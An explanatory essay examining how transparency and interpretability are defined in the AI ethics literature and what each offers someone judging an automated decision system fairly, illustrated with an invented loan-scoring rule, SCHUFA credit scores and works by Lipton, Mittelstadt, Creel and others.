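# Transparency and interpretability as grounds for judging AI systems fairly

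## What it takes to judge an AI system fairly

People ask for transparency and interpretability in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that help to decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. Both are meant to provide grounds for judging whether a system deserves to be relied on. "Transparency" is the usual word in official documents. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 AI ethics guidelines in which it was the most common principle. "Interpretability" is more common in technical writing. Authors disagree about what each word means and whether one quality includes the other.

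An auditor, a regulator, a court, a hospital choosing a product, or an applicant who has just been refused may need to judge an AI system. Each needs to know whether the system does what it should, whether it does so for acceptable reasons, and whether it will continue to. A good track record is evidence that the system does what it should. It is much weaker evidence about the system's reasons, and it predicts future performance only as far as future cases resemble past ones.

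### What makes the verdict fair

Judging an AI system fairly requires knowing how it works. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Neither the algorithm's inputs nor its decisions explain this pattern. If people can inspect the model, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas. A court can then determine what went wrong and what the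 bank has to change.

Mittelstadt acknowledges in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that how a model reached its output may be irrelevant when errors do little harm or when only predictive performance matters, but a mortgage refusal hardly fits either description.

A fair verdict also applies the same standard to all applicants, all vendors, and the human officials whom the system assists or replaces. The comparison with officials is contentious. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) raises the worry that people who demand full transparency of algorithms hold them to a higher standard than human deciders. A hiring committee may report that one candidate's references were weak and that another lacked experience, and people mostly accept those reasons without knowing what happened in the members' brains. The article concludes that an adequate standard would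 require only restricted access to a system's workings, though it admits that how to restrict it is a tricky question. A coarse reason from a machine is not automatically worth as much as one from a committee member, who can be asked a follow-up question. People can also hold algorithms to a lower standard than officials. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that bureaucrats already hide behind established procedures, and that the disinterested judgment of an expert system could prove an even better refuge.

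The people affected must also be able to contest the result. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) treats transparency as a background right because without it people could hardly check whether their other rights had been respected. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) adds that much of the justification for a decision comes from information about how it was made, and that algorithmic systems in their basic form do not provide this information.

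A legal right to contest a decision can achieve little in practice. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, explains that European data-protection law lets people demand human review, state their side and challenge the outcome when a credit score largely determines whether they get a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that by its own account stores data on about 68 million people. Advice centres collected complaints about it between March and May 2026. One consumer wrote to SCHUFA in early April to request information and a correction, and had received no reply by early May. Another was told only that the score was correct and could not be changed. These are deliberately striking cases, and vzbv warns that they do not show how often such things happen.

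### Three abilities and a loan score

Someone who has to reach a verdict of this kind needs to understand the system, to predict it and to question it. A small invented example makes the difference between these abilities easier to see. A lender scores each applicant as follows:

score = 2 × (years of steady income, counting at most 5) − 3 × (missed payments)

The lender approves anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with four years of steady income and one missed payment gets 8 − 3 = 5, so the lender approves the loan. With two missed payments, the same applicant gets 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses.

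Understanding the system means knowing how it gets from input to output. Anyone who reads the rule can see that a missed payment cancels out a year and a half of income and that income stops helping after the fifth year, so readers who dislike the rule know what they are objecting to.

Predicting the system means working out its output in advance. The refused applicant can work out that a fifth year of steady income, with no further missed payments, would bring the score to 10 − 6 = 4, which is enough for approval. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this predictability to the legal principle that judges follow precedent. People can only write contracts and make plans if they know roughly what the courts will do. That is a reason to follow precedent, even though to an engineer it looks odd to tie future decisions to past ones while methods keep improving.

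An auditor can question an AI system by testing it with cases they choose. For example, they might submit two loan applications that differ only in the address. If the lender's stated rule ignores the address but the scores differ, the lender is using something other than that rule.

Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another. In the mortgage story, questioning the system with ten test applicants reveals a pattern but not its cause. A broker who has sent hundreds of clients to one lender may predict its answers well without knowing how it reaches them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss the reverse case of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers knew its method but could not foresee its particular moves, because that would have required them to be as good at chess as it was. They could still justifiably predict that its moves would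 tend to lead to won games.

Real lenders use scores much like the invented one. SCHUFA's new score runs from 100 to 999 and consists of points for twelve criteria, which consumers can add up themselves. According to the law firm PwC Legal, the previous method drew on about 250 data points, and under the new one a person with no payment disruptions receives 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA calls the result "completely transparent." But according to its page *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only around 25 percent of companies have moved from its older industry scores to the new one, so a consumer can add up the points correctly and still face a lender that uses a different score.

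### Four versions of the same lender

Many AI systems contain no rules that a person wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as a model that learns patterns from data by adjusting the connections between nodes arranged in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In the usual design, a node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer.

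Apart from the cap on income, the loan rule works roughly like a single node with weights of 2 and −3 and a cut-off of 4. A large network differs in where its weights come from and how many it has. The lender chose 2 and −3 for reasons it could state. Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples, and no individual weight has to stand for anything as recognisable as a missed payment. Reading ten million weights at one per second, day and night, would take almost four months, and ten million is small by current standards. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of one trillion weights for Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI.

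Suppose the lender uses either the short rule or a network of ten million weights, and either publishes the one it uses or keeps it private.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Points rule | Anyone can read the rule and redo the sum | Applicants see only "approved" or "refused"; the lender's staff can redo the sum |
| Network of ten million weights | Anyone with suitable hardware can run the network and inspect every weight | Applicants see only "approved" or "refused"; the lender's staff can run the network and inspect every weight |

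If a lender withholds its decision procedure, an applicant cannot tell from the refusal letter whether the procedure is a three-line rule or ten million numbers. If the lender publishes the procedure, it has disclosed all of it in either case, but someone who receives the rule is in a very different position from someone who receives the numbers.

The columns of the grid differ in disclosure, which means making a system's rule, code, weights, training data, tests or records available. Disclosure can be partial. For example, a lender could release the weights but keep the training data secret. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, from "open source" models, whose code, data and documentation are also available on terms that let people use and modify them freely.

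The rows differ in comprehensibility, which is how well a given person can understand how a system gets from input to output. Mittelstadt refers to both differences when he writes that a model can be a black box either because observers have no access to its insides or because they have access but find them too complex.

The words "a given person" matter in that definition. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls opacity "subject-dependent" and lists developers, specialists in the field of use and ordinary users among the people who may or may not understand a model. Larsson and Heintz likewise treat "for whom?" as a key question about any demand for transparency. Anyone who can multiply can follow the loan rule, but an engineer and an applicant will learn different amounts from the same published network.

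How comprehensible an AI system is depends on its size as well as the type of model. Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer decision trees, which sort cases through a branching series of tests, as the inspectable alternative to neural networks. A single small tree is easy to inspect, but HART, a policing model that *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* discusses, combines many hundreds of trees with nearly 4.5 million decision points in total. No person could feasibly search those for an explanation.

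### Two words without an agreed meaning

Definitions of transparency differ, so some authors would object to calling the columns "transparency" and the rows "interpretability", though those labels would be simpler and other authors more or less use them. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) uses transparency mainly to mean disclosing a system's technical properties. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines it as requiring that people without a technical background can both access and understand how the system works internally and how it reaches decisions. The published network is transparent only under the first definition.

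The disagreement can even reverse a verdict. Hohensinner and colleagues classify open-weight language models as transparent and closed-weight ones as opaque. Applied to the lender, their classification makes the published network transparent and the withheld rule opaque. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, transparency is how well a programmer or auditor can see what a model is doing. In their sense, the withheld rule is transparent to the lender's own programmers, and the published network isn't transparent to anyone.

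Papers also disagree about what "interpretability" means. For Hohensinner and colleagues, it is a passive property of a model, the extent to which humans can understand its structure and mechanisms directly, without auxiliary tools. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* uses the word mainly for post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method or the model itself produces after training. These meanings are nearly opposite, since post-hoc explanations are for models that people cannot understand directly.

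The field has not settled this disagreement. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that key terms vary in meaning across the literature. Practitioners partly agree. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that practitioners in 10 of 15 interviews took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. But a third of the interviews differed on this basic term, and a regulator who writes "transparency" or "interpretability" into a rule cannot count on everyone reading it the same way. Using "disclosure" and "comprehensibility" instead avoids this problem, and the other two terms can be kept for reporting what a particular author means by them.

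Before most of this literature existed, Bostrom and Yudkowsky listed criteria that apply to humans who perform social functions and that should equally apply to an algorithm meant to replace human judgment. The criteria are responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability, and not leaving innocent people to "scream with helpless frustration". Transparency and predictability are separate criteria, so a designer who has achieved one still has to check for the other. The list does not include interpretability, perhaps because their phrase "transparent to inspection" already covers much of what later authors mean by it.

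Some later authors have made the nesting claim, which holds that one of the two concepts contains the other. Lipton's widely used 2018 taxonomy makes transparency a kind of interpretability, whereas *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* counts interpretability among the components of transparency. Mittelstadt instead uses the two words for different questions, one about how a model functions and the other about how people designed, tested and govern it. If neither concept contains the other, a regulator has to ask for both. If transparency contained interpretability, a regulator who obtained the first would also have the second, and the lender who published ten million weights would have nothing left to supply.

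According to the related fallback view, interpretability means explanations from extra tools, which are second-best and needed only where transparency fails. The published loan rule fits this view well, because an applicant who can redo the sum gains little from a tool that reports "refused mainly because of two missed payments". The published network fits less easily. If transparency is equated with disclosure, it has not failed there, yet the applicant still doesn't know why the lender refused.

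## Transparency as a kind of interpretability, with explanation as the fallback

The best-known version of the nesting claim makes transparency one kind of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning papers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He sorted the meanings he found into transparency, which covers properties that help people understand how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which can be useful even if it leaves the workings obscure. On this scheme, a model can be interpretable because it is transparent or because someone has found a way to explain its outputs, though Lipton adds that the line between the two is not absolute.

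### Lipton's three levels of transparency

The strictest level is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan rule passes easily, since it needs only two multiplications, a subtraction and a comparison with 4. The network fails because someone who spent five seconds on each of its ten million weights would need about 579 days without a break to get the answer for one applicant. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but 579 days is too long by any sensible standard.

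A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan rule, 2 is the amount added for each year of steady income and 3 is the amount subtracted for each missed payment. The network's inputs may be just as easy to explain, but its training doesn't ensure that its weights correspond to anything a person could name.

Lipton's example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why readable parts matter. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. Someone who sees a negative weight next to "asthma" can object to it, whereas the model's accuracy on past patients does not reveal the problem.

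Readable weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that a model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. If the lender fitted its weights to past loans instead of choosing them, the −3 for a missed payment might shrink once the lender added applicants' debts to the inputs, even though the missed payments had not changed.

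Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges on a unique solution, even with new data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Transparency at this level matters little to an applicant, but it matters to an auditor who must approve a model that the lender will retrain every month.

Simulatability helps a judge most, because a person who can redo the sum can predict the output and test the rule by hand on invented cases. The same ability lets people game the system. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which weights and adds up inputs much as the loan rule does, and cited interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, but this doesn't make them more likely to repay.

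### What post-hoc explanations add

The post-hoc explanations that Lipton surveys include text that a second model writes, pictures of what a network has learned, and past cases that the model treats as similar. Some are local, meaning they describe the model's behaviour only around one case.

The loan rule shows how a local explanation can be correct and still mislead. Suppose the lender withholds the rule, and a tool works out what mattered for each applicant by changing the inputs slightly and watching the score. An applicant with seven years of steady income and three missed payments scores 10 − 9 = 1. The rule counts at most five years, so the tool reports that income made no difference. Another applicant, with three years and one missed payment, scores 6 − 3 = 3, and the tool reports that another year would add 2 points. Both reports are true, but applicants who compared them could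 easily conclude that the lender judges them by different rules.

Developers can add post-hoc explanations to an opaque model without making it less accurate. Lipton describes transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing notions and doesn't call explanation second-best. He thinks deep networks have a clear advantage for some kinds of explanation because they learn representations rich enough to visualise or put into words. He also warns that developers might, deliberately or not, optimise a system to produce plausible but misleading explanations.

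### How the fallback view follows

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, supply definitions that do produce a ranking. They write L for the algorithm that a computer has learned from a set of records, R. Each record has values for the features, F, and there is a known outcome, T. For a lender, a record would be a past loan, the features would include income and missed payments, and the outcome would be whether the borrower repaid. An interpretation, I, is a function that takes all of these and returns a representation of L's logic. An explanation, E, is the understanding that the user gets from it:

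E = I(L(R × F, T))

Because E depends on the user, two people can get different explanations from the same interpretation.

An interpretation, I, is explicit to the extent that its intended user can readily understand it, and faithful to the extent that its logic resembles L's. A model is transparent only if the user can readily understand I and its logic is identical to L's. If a separate tool provides the interpretation, the system is interpretable but not transparent.

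| What the applicant receives | Can the applicant understand it? | Does its logic match the model's? |
|---|---|---|
| The points rule | Yes | Yes, it is the model |
| The network's ten million weights | No | Yes, they are the model |
| A tool's report on the network: "refused mainly because of two missed payments" | Yes | Not necessarily |

If a model is simple enough to serve as its own interpretation, an explanation tool can at best repeat what the user can already see, and may do so wrongly. If the model is too large for that, the user has to accept an account that differs from the model and is likely to be less faithful than the model would have been as its own interpretation. Explanation tools are therefore a fallback, worth using only where transparency in this sense is missing.

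In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) use the same order in their definition. An AI system is explainable if people can interpret the model itself or, failing that, if it comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. The second option is hard to satisfy because a faithful explanation has to be true to the model and contain enough information to compute the output for a given input, while an interpretable one has to be compact. For the loan network, an explanation that met all of these conditions would be a short rule that gave the network's answer for every applicant, so the lender could use the rule instead of the network. If no such rule exists, the explanation has to sacrifice either compactness or some faithfulness, and researchers can measure how much faithfulness it loses.

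An explanation from a separate tool can still be useful, even if it is second best to transparency. Rosenfeld and Richardson cite work in which such a tool exposed text classifiers that were accurate for the wrong reasons, relying on a document's heading instead of its content. They think these explanations can support trust based on predictability. When users suspect a mistake, however, Rosenfeld and Richardson want the system to be transparent and "not merely interpretable", and they accept that this may reduce performance. An applicant who contests a refusal suspects a mistake, so on their view a separate tool's explanation is least adequate for contested decisions.

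### Explanations for different listeners

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, divide systems differently. A system is opaque if users cannot see how it turns inputs into outputs. It is interpretable if they can see, study and understand its mathematics. It is "comprehensible" if, along with its output, it produces symbols, usually words or images, that help users relate the output to the input. An interpretable system has to be transparent, but a comprehensible one can be opaque. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls a system that is both comprehensible and opaque a "communicating black box".

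Lipton counts every transparent model as interpretable, and an opaque model can be interpretable too if it comes with good explanations. Doran and colleagues reverse this nesting by treating every interpretable model as transparent, and they put opaque models with explanations in another category.

Doran and colleagues also don't treat the symbols as a poor substitute for the mathematics. They compare the two to how a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient and to a colleague. The doctor tells the patient what the tests indicated without describing how they work, but can trace the technical path from symptoms to diagnosis for the colleague. The patient's explanation is less detailed, but it is the one the patient can use. An applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying is in much the same position as the patient, while an auditor who suspects discrimination needs the technical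 explanation.

In their view, neither sort of system provides an explanation by itself, because the user still has to put the reasoning together. People with different background knowledge may do that differently. If two auditors see that a lender's model gives weight to an applicant's address, one could conclude that the lender discriminates and the other that it allows for local house prices.

Markus and colleagues consider the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems unnecessary in practice. They argue that when people cannot access a model's workings, this limits how accurately an explanation can describe the model, so the requirement of faithfulness already covers the problem. But the reason a system is opaque matters to a court. Doran and colleagues' "opaque" category includes both secret workings and workings too complex to follow. A court can remedy secrecy by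 ordering disclosure, but disclosure would do little to make a network of ten million weights understandable.

### True by definition, or a claim about people

Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition of transparency requires that users can understand the system. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise counts a model as transparent if a human can understand its behaviour mechanistically. The statement that people can understand transparent systems is therefore true by definition, and it gives a judge no information about any particular system. A vendor who advertises a credit model as transparent in this sense is claiming that people can understand it, and the judge still has to find out whether they can.

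If "transparent" means that the developer has disclosed the system, the statement becomes an empirical claim that can turn out to be false. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe how it fails for deep learning. They define interpretability in terms of a model's "structural transparency", the ability to understand or approximate its inner workings. A person can typically inspect all of a deep learning model's code, yet interpreting the model is nearly impossible in practice. They compare this to a pseudo-random number generator, a program that follows fixed steps but whose output looks random. They also hold that nobody can interpret a model they have no access to, however simple it is. On their account, disclosure is necessary for interpretability but does not guarantee it.

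The comparison also shows that disclosure can provide some of a judge's abilities without the others. Anyone with the generator's code and starting number can run it to get the exact next output. An applicant with suitable hardware could likewise run the published network to learn its decision in advance, then change the address and run it again. The applicant could then predict and question the system one case at a time without understanding why it gives those answers.

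Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, offer a reading between these two. After listing several conflicting uses of "transparency", they treat it as an inherent characteristic of a system that enables someone to interpret it, whether or not anyone does. Decision trees have this characteristic, but neural networks of any substantial size don't. Čyras and colleagues acknowledge that even a decision tree takes work to interpret, and the person who has to judge a system may be unable to interpret it even if some expert can. That person again has to try interpreting the system to find out whether they can.

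The definitions can still serve as requirements. A regulator could adopt simulatability and specify the reader and a time limit, for example by requiring that an applicant be able to recompute a score from the published rule within ten minutes. Someone would then have to test how many applicants can do this.

### Large trees and small networks

Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that very large ones could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. This suggests that a regulator could not avoid such tests by approving certain types of model.

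A decision tree with twenty full levels of yes-or-no tests contains 1,048,575 tests. Reading them all at five seconds each would take about 61 days without a break. A small network with two inputs, three middle nodes and one output has nine weights, which a person could work through in under a minute. The network may still be less decomposable than the tree, because its middle nodes need not stand for anything recognisable.

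Any one applicant passes through only twenty of the tree's tests, so checking a single decision takes less than two minutes. Lipton notes that simulatability may therefore come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one output. An applicant checking a refusal needs only the second, but an auditor who wants to know whether any branch penalises people from a certain district may have to search the whole tree.

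Rosenfeld and Richardson agree that a tree with thousands of rules is no longer explicit, and add that larger trees are often more accurate. So a lender has a reason to let its tree grow past the point where people can follow it. Gambhir and colleagues rate ensembles of decision trees as somewhat interpretable because each input leads to the output through simple steps. That rating is hard to apply to HART, a policing model of hundreds of trees.

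Simple models can also be hard to understand because of their inputs. Lipton observes that linear models often match the performance of deep networks only if engineers first transform the raw data heavily. A lender could publish a points rule with six weights whose inputs combined hundreds of account records. Applicants could multiply the inputs by the weights and still not know what the inputs measured.

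### Whether people meet the same standard

Lipton also questions whether transparency should rank above post-hoc explanation. People often count human decision-makers as interpretable because they can explain their actions, but human brains have none of his three kinds of transparency. People explain their decisions post hoc, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Most human institutions already rely on such explanations, even if they are second-best.

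In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and accept that deep networks create a tension between capability and transparency. But they argue that it is a double standard to demand a system's inner workings when nobody asks the same of officials. Judging whether someone will repay a loan involves hunches and first impressions, and they quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. Officials are also often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

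*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* uses a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what kind of explanation would be enough. We can explain behaviour physically, in terms of matter and its properties; by design, in terms of how parts work together; or from what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in terms of beliefs and desires. Someone who asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday wants to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, not a catalogue of her brain states. Courts and officials also justify their decisions at this intentional level, so the paper argues that algorithms that assist or replace them should do the same. For this purpose, it treats such explanations as the first choice rather than a fallback, ahead of those that aim at a tool's "architectural innards".

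Zerilli and colleagues think the double standard does practical harm. They criticise a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee. The committee conceded that full technical transparency may be impossible for some AI systems, but it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate. Human decision-makers in these areas cannot meet the standard either, and a more accurate system might do the most good there.

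The demand may fall on machines for a psychological reason. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a suggestion by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, applicants' comfort with human decision-makers is partly based on an illusion. Machines may still need to meet a higher standard, even if people demand it for a bad reason.

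Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it transparent enough. He argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person and comparatively safe because human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no human would make. He expects, for example, that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an AI system may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. He would also not entrust decisions to new and diverse kinds of humans if their hidden processes were as unpredictable.

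Hill does not fully support his claims about how safe human opacity is, and its predictability might be little comfort to applicants rejected by a prejudiced loan officer. He also treats stability, uniformity and safety as what matters, so a developer who could establish them by other means would have answered him without making the system any easier to understand.

Scale is another reason to ask more of machines. Lipton notes that college admissions decisions attributed to virtues such as "leadership" have often disguised discrimination, and he warns against reproducing such behaviour at scale. A flaw in a lending model affects everyone who applies to any lender that uses it, whereas a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants that officer handles, who can try another branch.

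We can also ask more of a model than of a human committee. A lender can rerun its model on an application with one detail changed, as often as an auditor likes, without the earlier runs having to influence the later ones. A committee that has refused an applicant can't consider the case again as if for the first time. An auditor also can't look inside a committee member's brain, and doing so would raise privacy objections even if the technology existed.

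These differences are a better reason to test the loan network more strictly than to replace it with the points rule. To justify replacing it, one would have to show that testing misses faults that a reader of the rule would catch. That could happen with a fault like the one in the pneumonia model. A tester would have found that fault by comparing otherwise identical patients with and without asthma, but only after thinking of asthma. Someone reading a short list of weights would have seen it without suspecting it first.

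## Interpretability as part of transparency, and the view that neither contains the other

Someone who reads the pneumonia model's weights can see that it rates patients with asthma as lower risk, but can't see that those patients died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Learning that requires finding out where the data came from. Some authors therefore define transparency broadly, so that it covers a system's data, its tests and the people responsible for it, with an understandable model as only one part. This reverses Lipton's scheme, in which transparency is part of interpretability.

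### Why a property of the model may be too little

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, compare two uses of the word "transparency". Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds tools for explaining models, mostly treat transparency as a property of an algorithm. Lawyers, including those who drafted the European Union's AI Act, treat it as a quality of the relationships between a system and its developers, owners, users and the wider society. The researchers' use equates transparency with interpretability, which Gyevnar and colleagues define as a model being simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to understand how it derives its output. They consider this use too restrictive.

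Their main reason is that transparency in law serves other goals. A trustworthy system gives its users good reasons to accept its outputs as correct, while an accountable one lets people assign blame when an output is wrong. These goals can require different information. Suppose the lender applies its points rule to self-employed people, whose income is rarely steady, although it has tested the rule only on employees. Reading the rule would not reveal this, but a record of the tests would, and a record of who approved the rule would show whom to hold responsible.

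Gyevnar and colleagues also think that a simple model may need someone to explain it. The weights of a linear model will probably mean nothing to a layperson, so transparency should include communication as well as documentation. They suggest that where people already have a right to an explanation from a human decision-maker, the duty to give one should still apply when the process is automated. The duty comes from the decision and its effects on someone, whatever kind of model the lender uses.

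Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, gives a further reason to look beyond the model. Every system's designers chose it for a purpose and had grounds for thinking it adequate, and other people can examine those grounds even if the mechanism is hard to follow. He imagines a credit model that learns to associate good clothes with high income. The correlation might be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model. To do that, the reviewer has to know that clothing is an input but doesn't have to follow the calculation.

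### When documents stand in for understanding

Treating interpretability as one part of transparency has an obvious weakness, because a vendor can supply only the easy parts. A lender whose network has ten million weights could describe its training data, report its test results, name a responsible manager and write clear instructions for its staff. Despite all this disclosure, a refused applicant would know no more about why the network refused her. A certificate calling the system transparent would mislead anyone who took that to mean the model was understandable.

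Gyevnar and colleagues favour the broad meaning, but they supply evidence for this objection. They distinguish user-empowering transparency, which helps people interpret a system's output, from compliance-oriented transparency, the documents, logs and checks that show a provider has followed the rules. Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, many providers could certify themselves, and those who followed the official industrial standards would be presumed to comply. Because industry influences the bodies that write these standards, Gyevnar and colleagues expect those bodies to emphasise compliance-oriented transparency.

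Explanations can also become a formality. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Edwards and Veale's warning that a right to an explanation could permit poor automated decisions as long as each person received some explanation, even one that was useless for challenging the outcome. Gyevnar and colleagues add that an incorrect explanation is arguably more damaging than none, so they want assessors to examine a model and its explanation tool as one unit. But if every improvement to the tool meant certifying the whole system again, the lender would have a reason to keep an outdated tool.

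The objection counts against using one word for requirements that differ greatly in difficulty, but the documents are still as valuable as before. A regulator could list each requirement separately and refuse to accept good test results in place of an account of the model. It would then make no difference whether the regulator called the whole list transparency, because the list itself would set the requirements.

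### Questions about the model and questions about its makers

Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" only for questions about the model and "transparency" for questions about the people behind it. He describes several sources of answers to questions of transparency. Documentation for a dataset records how people collected and cleaned it, what gaps it has, and which features could act as proxies for characteristics such as ethnicity. A "model card" reports a model's intended uses and how its performance varies between groups of people. An algorithmic impact assessment requires a public agency to consider fairness and outside review before it buys a system, and the Canadian government has adapted one for its own purchasing.

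On Mittelstadt's definitions, neither transparency nor interpretability guarantees the other. An agency could complete all of these documents for a network that nobody understands, and an applicant could understand the points rule completely without knowing who chose the 2 and the −3 or whether anyone had tested them. He gives interpretability a "supplementary but supportive" role in transparency, because a regulator may need an understandable model, or explanations of particular decisions, to carry out an audit. This practical connection doesn't make one a part of the other.

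Mittelstadt adds traceability, which concerns the records people need to investigate a system's behaviour afterwards. Suppose the lender retrains its network every month and keeps only the latest weights. An applicant it refused in March complains in June. The lender can run the June network on her application, publish every weight and even hire someone who understands them all, but without the right records, neither disclosure nor comprehension can establish what the March network did.

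### Knowing the rule, the code and the run

Mittelstadt separates the model from its surroundings, while Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, finds similar gaps within a single computer system. She considers only what remains obscure to skilled people with full access. She divides transparency into three forms and argues that they have no necessary connection, although improving one sometimes improves another.

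Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program follows. People can lack it because no person wrote the algorithm. In genetic programming, a computer repeatedly recombines and mutates pieces of the programs that did best at a task, and the resulting program may be too long and unintuitive for anyone to understand. People can also lack it for programs they wrote themselves. Climate scientists build large models by joining smaller ones of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and they often get these to work together with "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical justification. A model can therefore appear to follow a tidy algorithm that the kludges have altered.

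Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors unknown to cosmologists by comparing the results. The loan score program could also contain a coding error. Suppose a programmer mistakenly caps steady income at four years instead of five. Under the published rule, an applicant with five years and two missed payments scores 10 − 6 = 4, enough for approval. The program computes 8 − 6 = 2 and rejects the application, so anyone who relied on the rule would have predicted the wrong decision.

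Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which corrupts the data even if the program is faultless. Creel also discusses the risk scores that courts use in decisions about bail and sentencing. These scores often count earlier arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the data carry that bias into the scores, and nobody could find it by reading the algorithm or the code. Similarly, the lender might have another customer's missed payment in an applicant's file. The applicant has four years of steady income and one missed payment of her own, so she should score 5, but the program gives her 2 even though it contains no error.

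With neural networks, a researcher can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. Given the weights and an input, a researcher can trace each neuron's response, at least in a smaller network, and so knows in one sense how the code produces its result. But the trace doesn't explain why the network classified the input correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so Creel concludes that functional transparency is missing. If knowing one aspect of a program often doesn't bring knowledge of another, then asking whether "transparency" as a whole brings understanding is too crude.

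Creel's scheme also differs from Lipton's in that she counts some post-hoc explanation as transparency, while he counts none. One of her examples is LIME, a tool that explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar cases. For a doctor, LIME might list a patient's sneezing and headache as the reasons a program diagnosed flu. The program never used such a short list, but a trace of its actual steps would be useless to the doctor. Calling the list transparency seems generous, given that Creel herself describes it as an "ersatz explanation" wrapped around the real process. Still, it is hard to call the list second-best for someone who could not use the trace.

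### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person. In his 2009 definition, which Greif quotes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning those that matter for knowledge of it. The process is essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

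On this definition, a system can be opaque to one person and not to another at the same time. While the lender withholds the points rule, the rule is opaque to applicants but not to the staff who apply it. Once the lender publishes the rule, it is no longer opaque to applicants who read it. The network is opaque to both applicants and staff before and after publication. Researchers might one day work out what it does, and it would then be opaque to applicants but not to the researchers.

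Greif adds that people differ in what they want to know about a process, and that there is often no universal standard for which elements are relevant. He takes "essentially" to refer to people's actual limits, not to a permanent feature of the process.

If transparency and interpretability each depend on a person and a time, it is harder to say that one contains the other, because authors who say so usually treat both as qualities of the system. A regulator who requires "a transparent system" would also need to say to whom it must be transparent, and when. Humphreys's definition would be awkward to use as that requirement, because a process is still opaque to someone who knows every relevant element but one. A definition that allows degrees of opacity is more useful to a judge.

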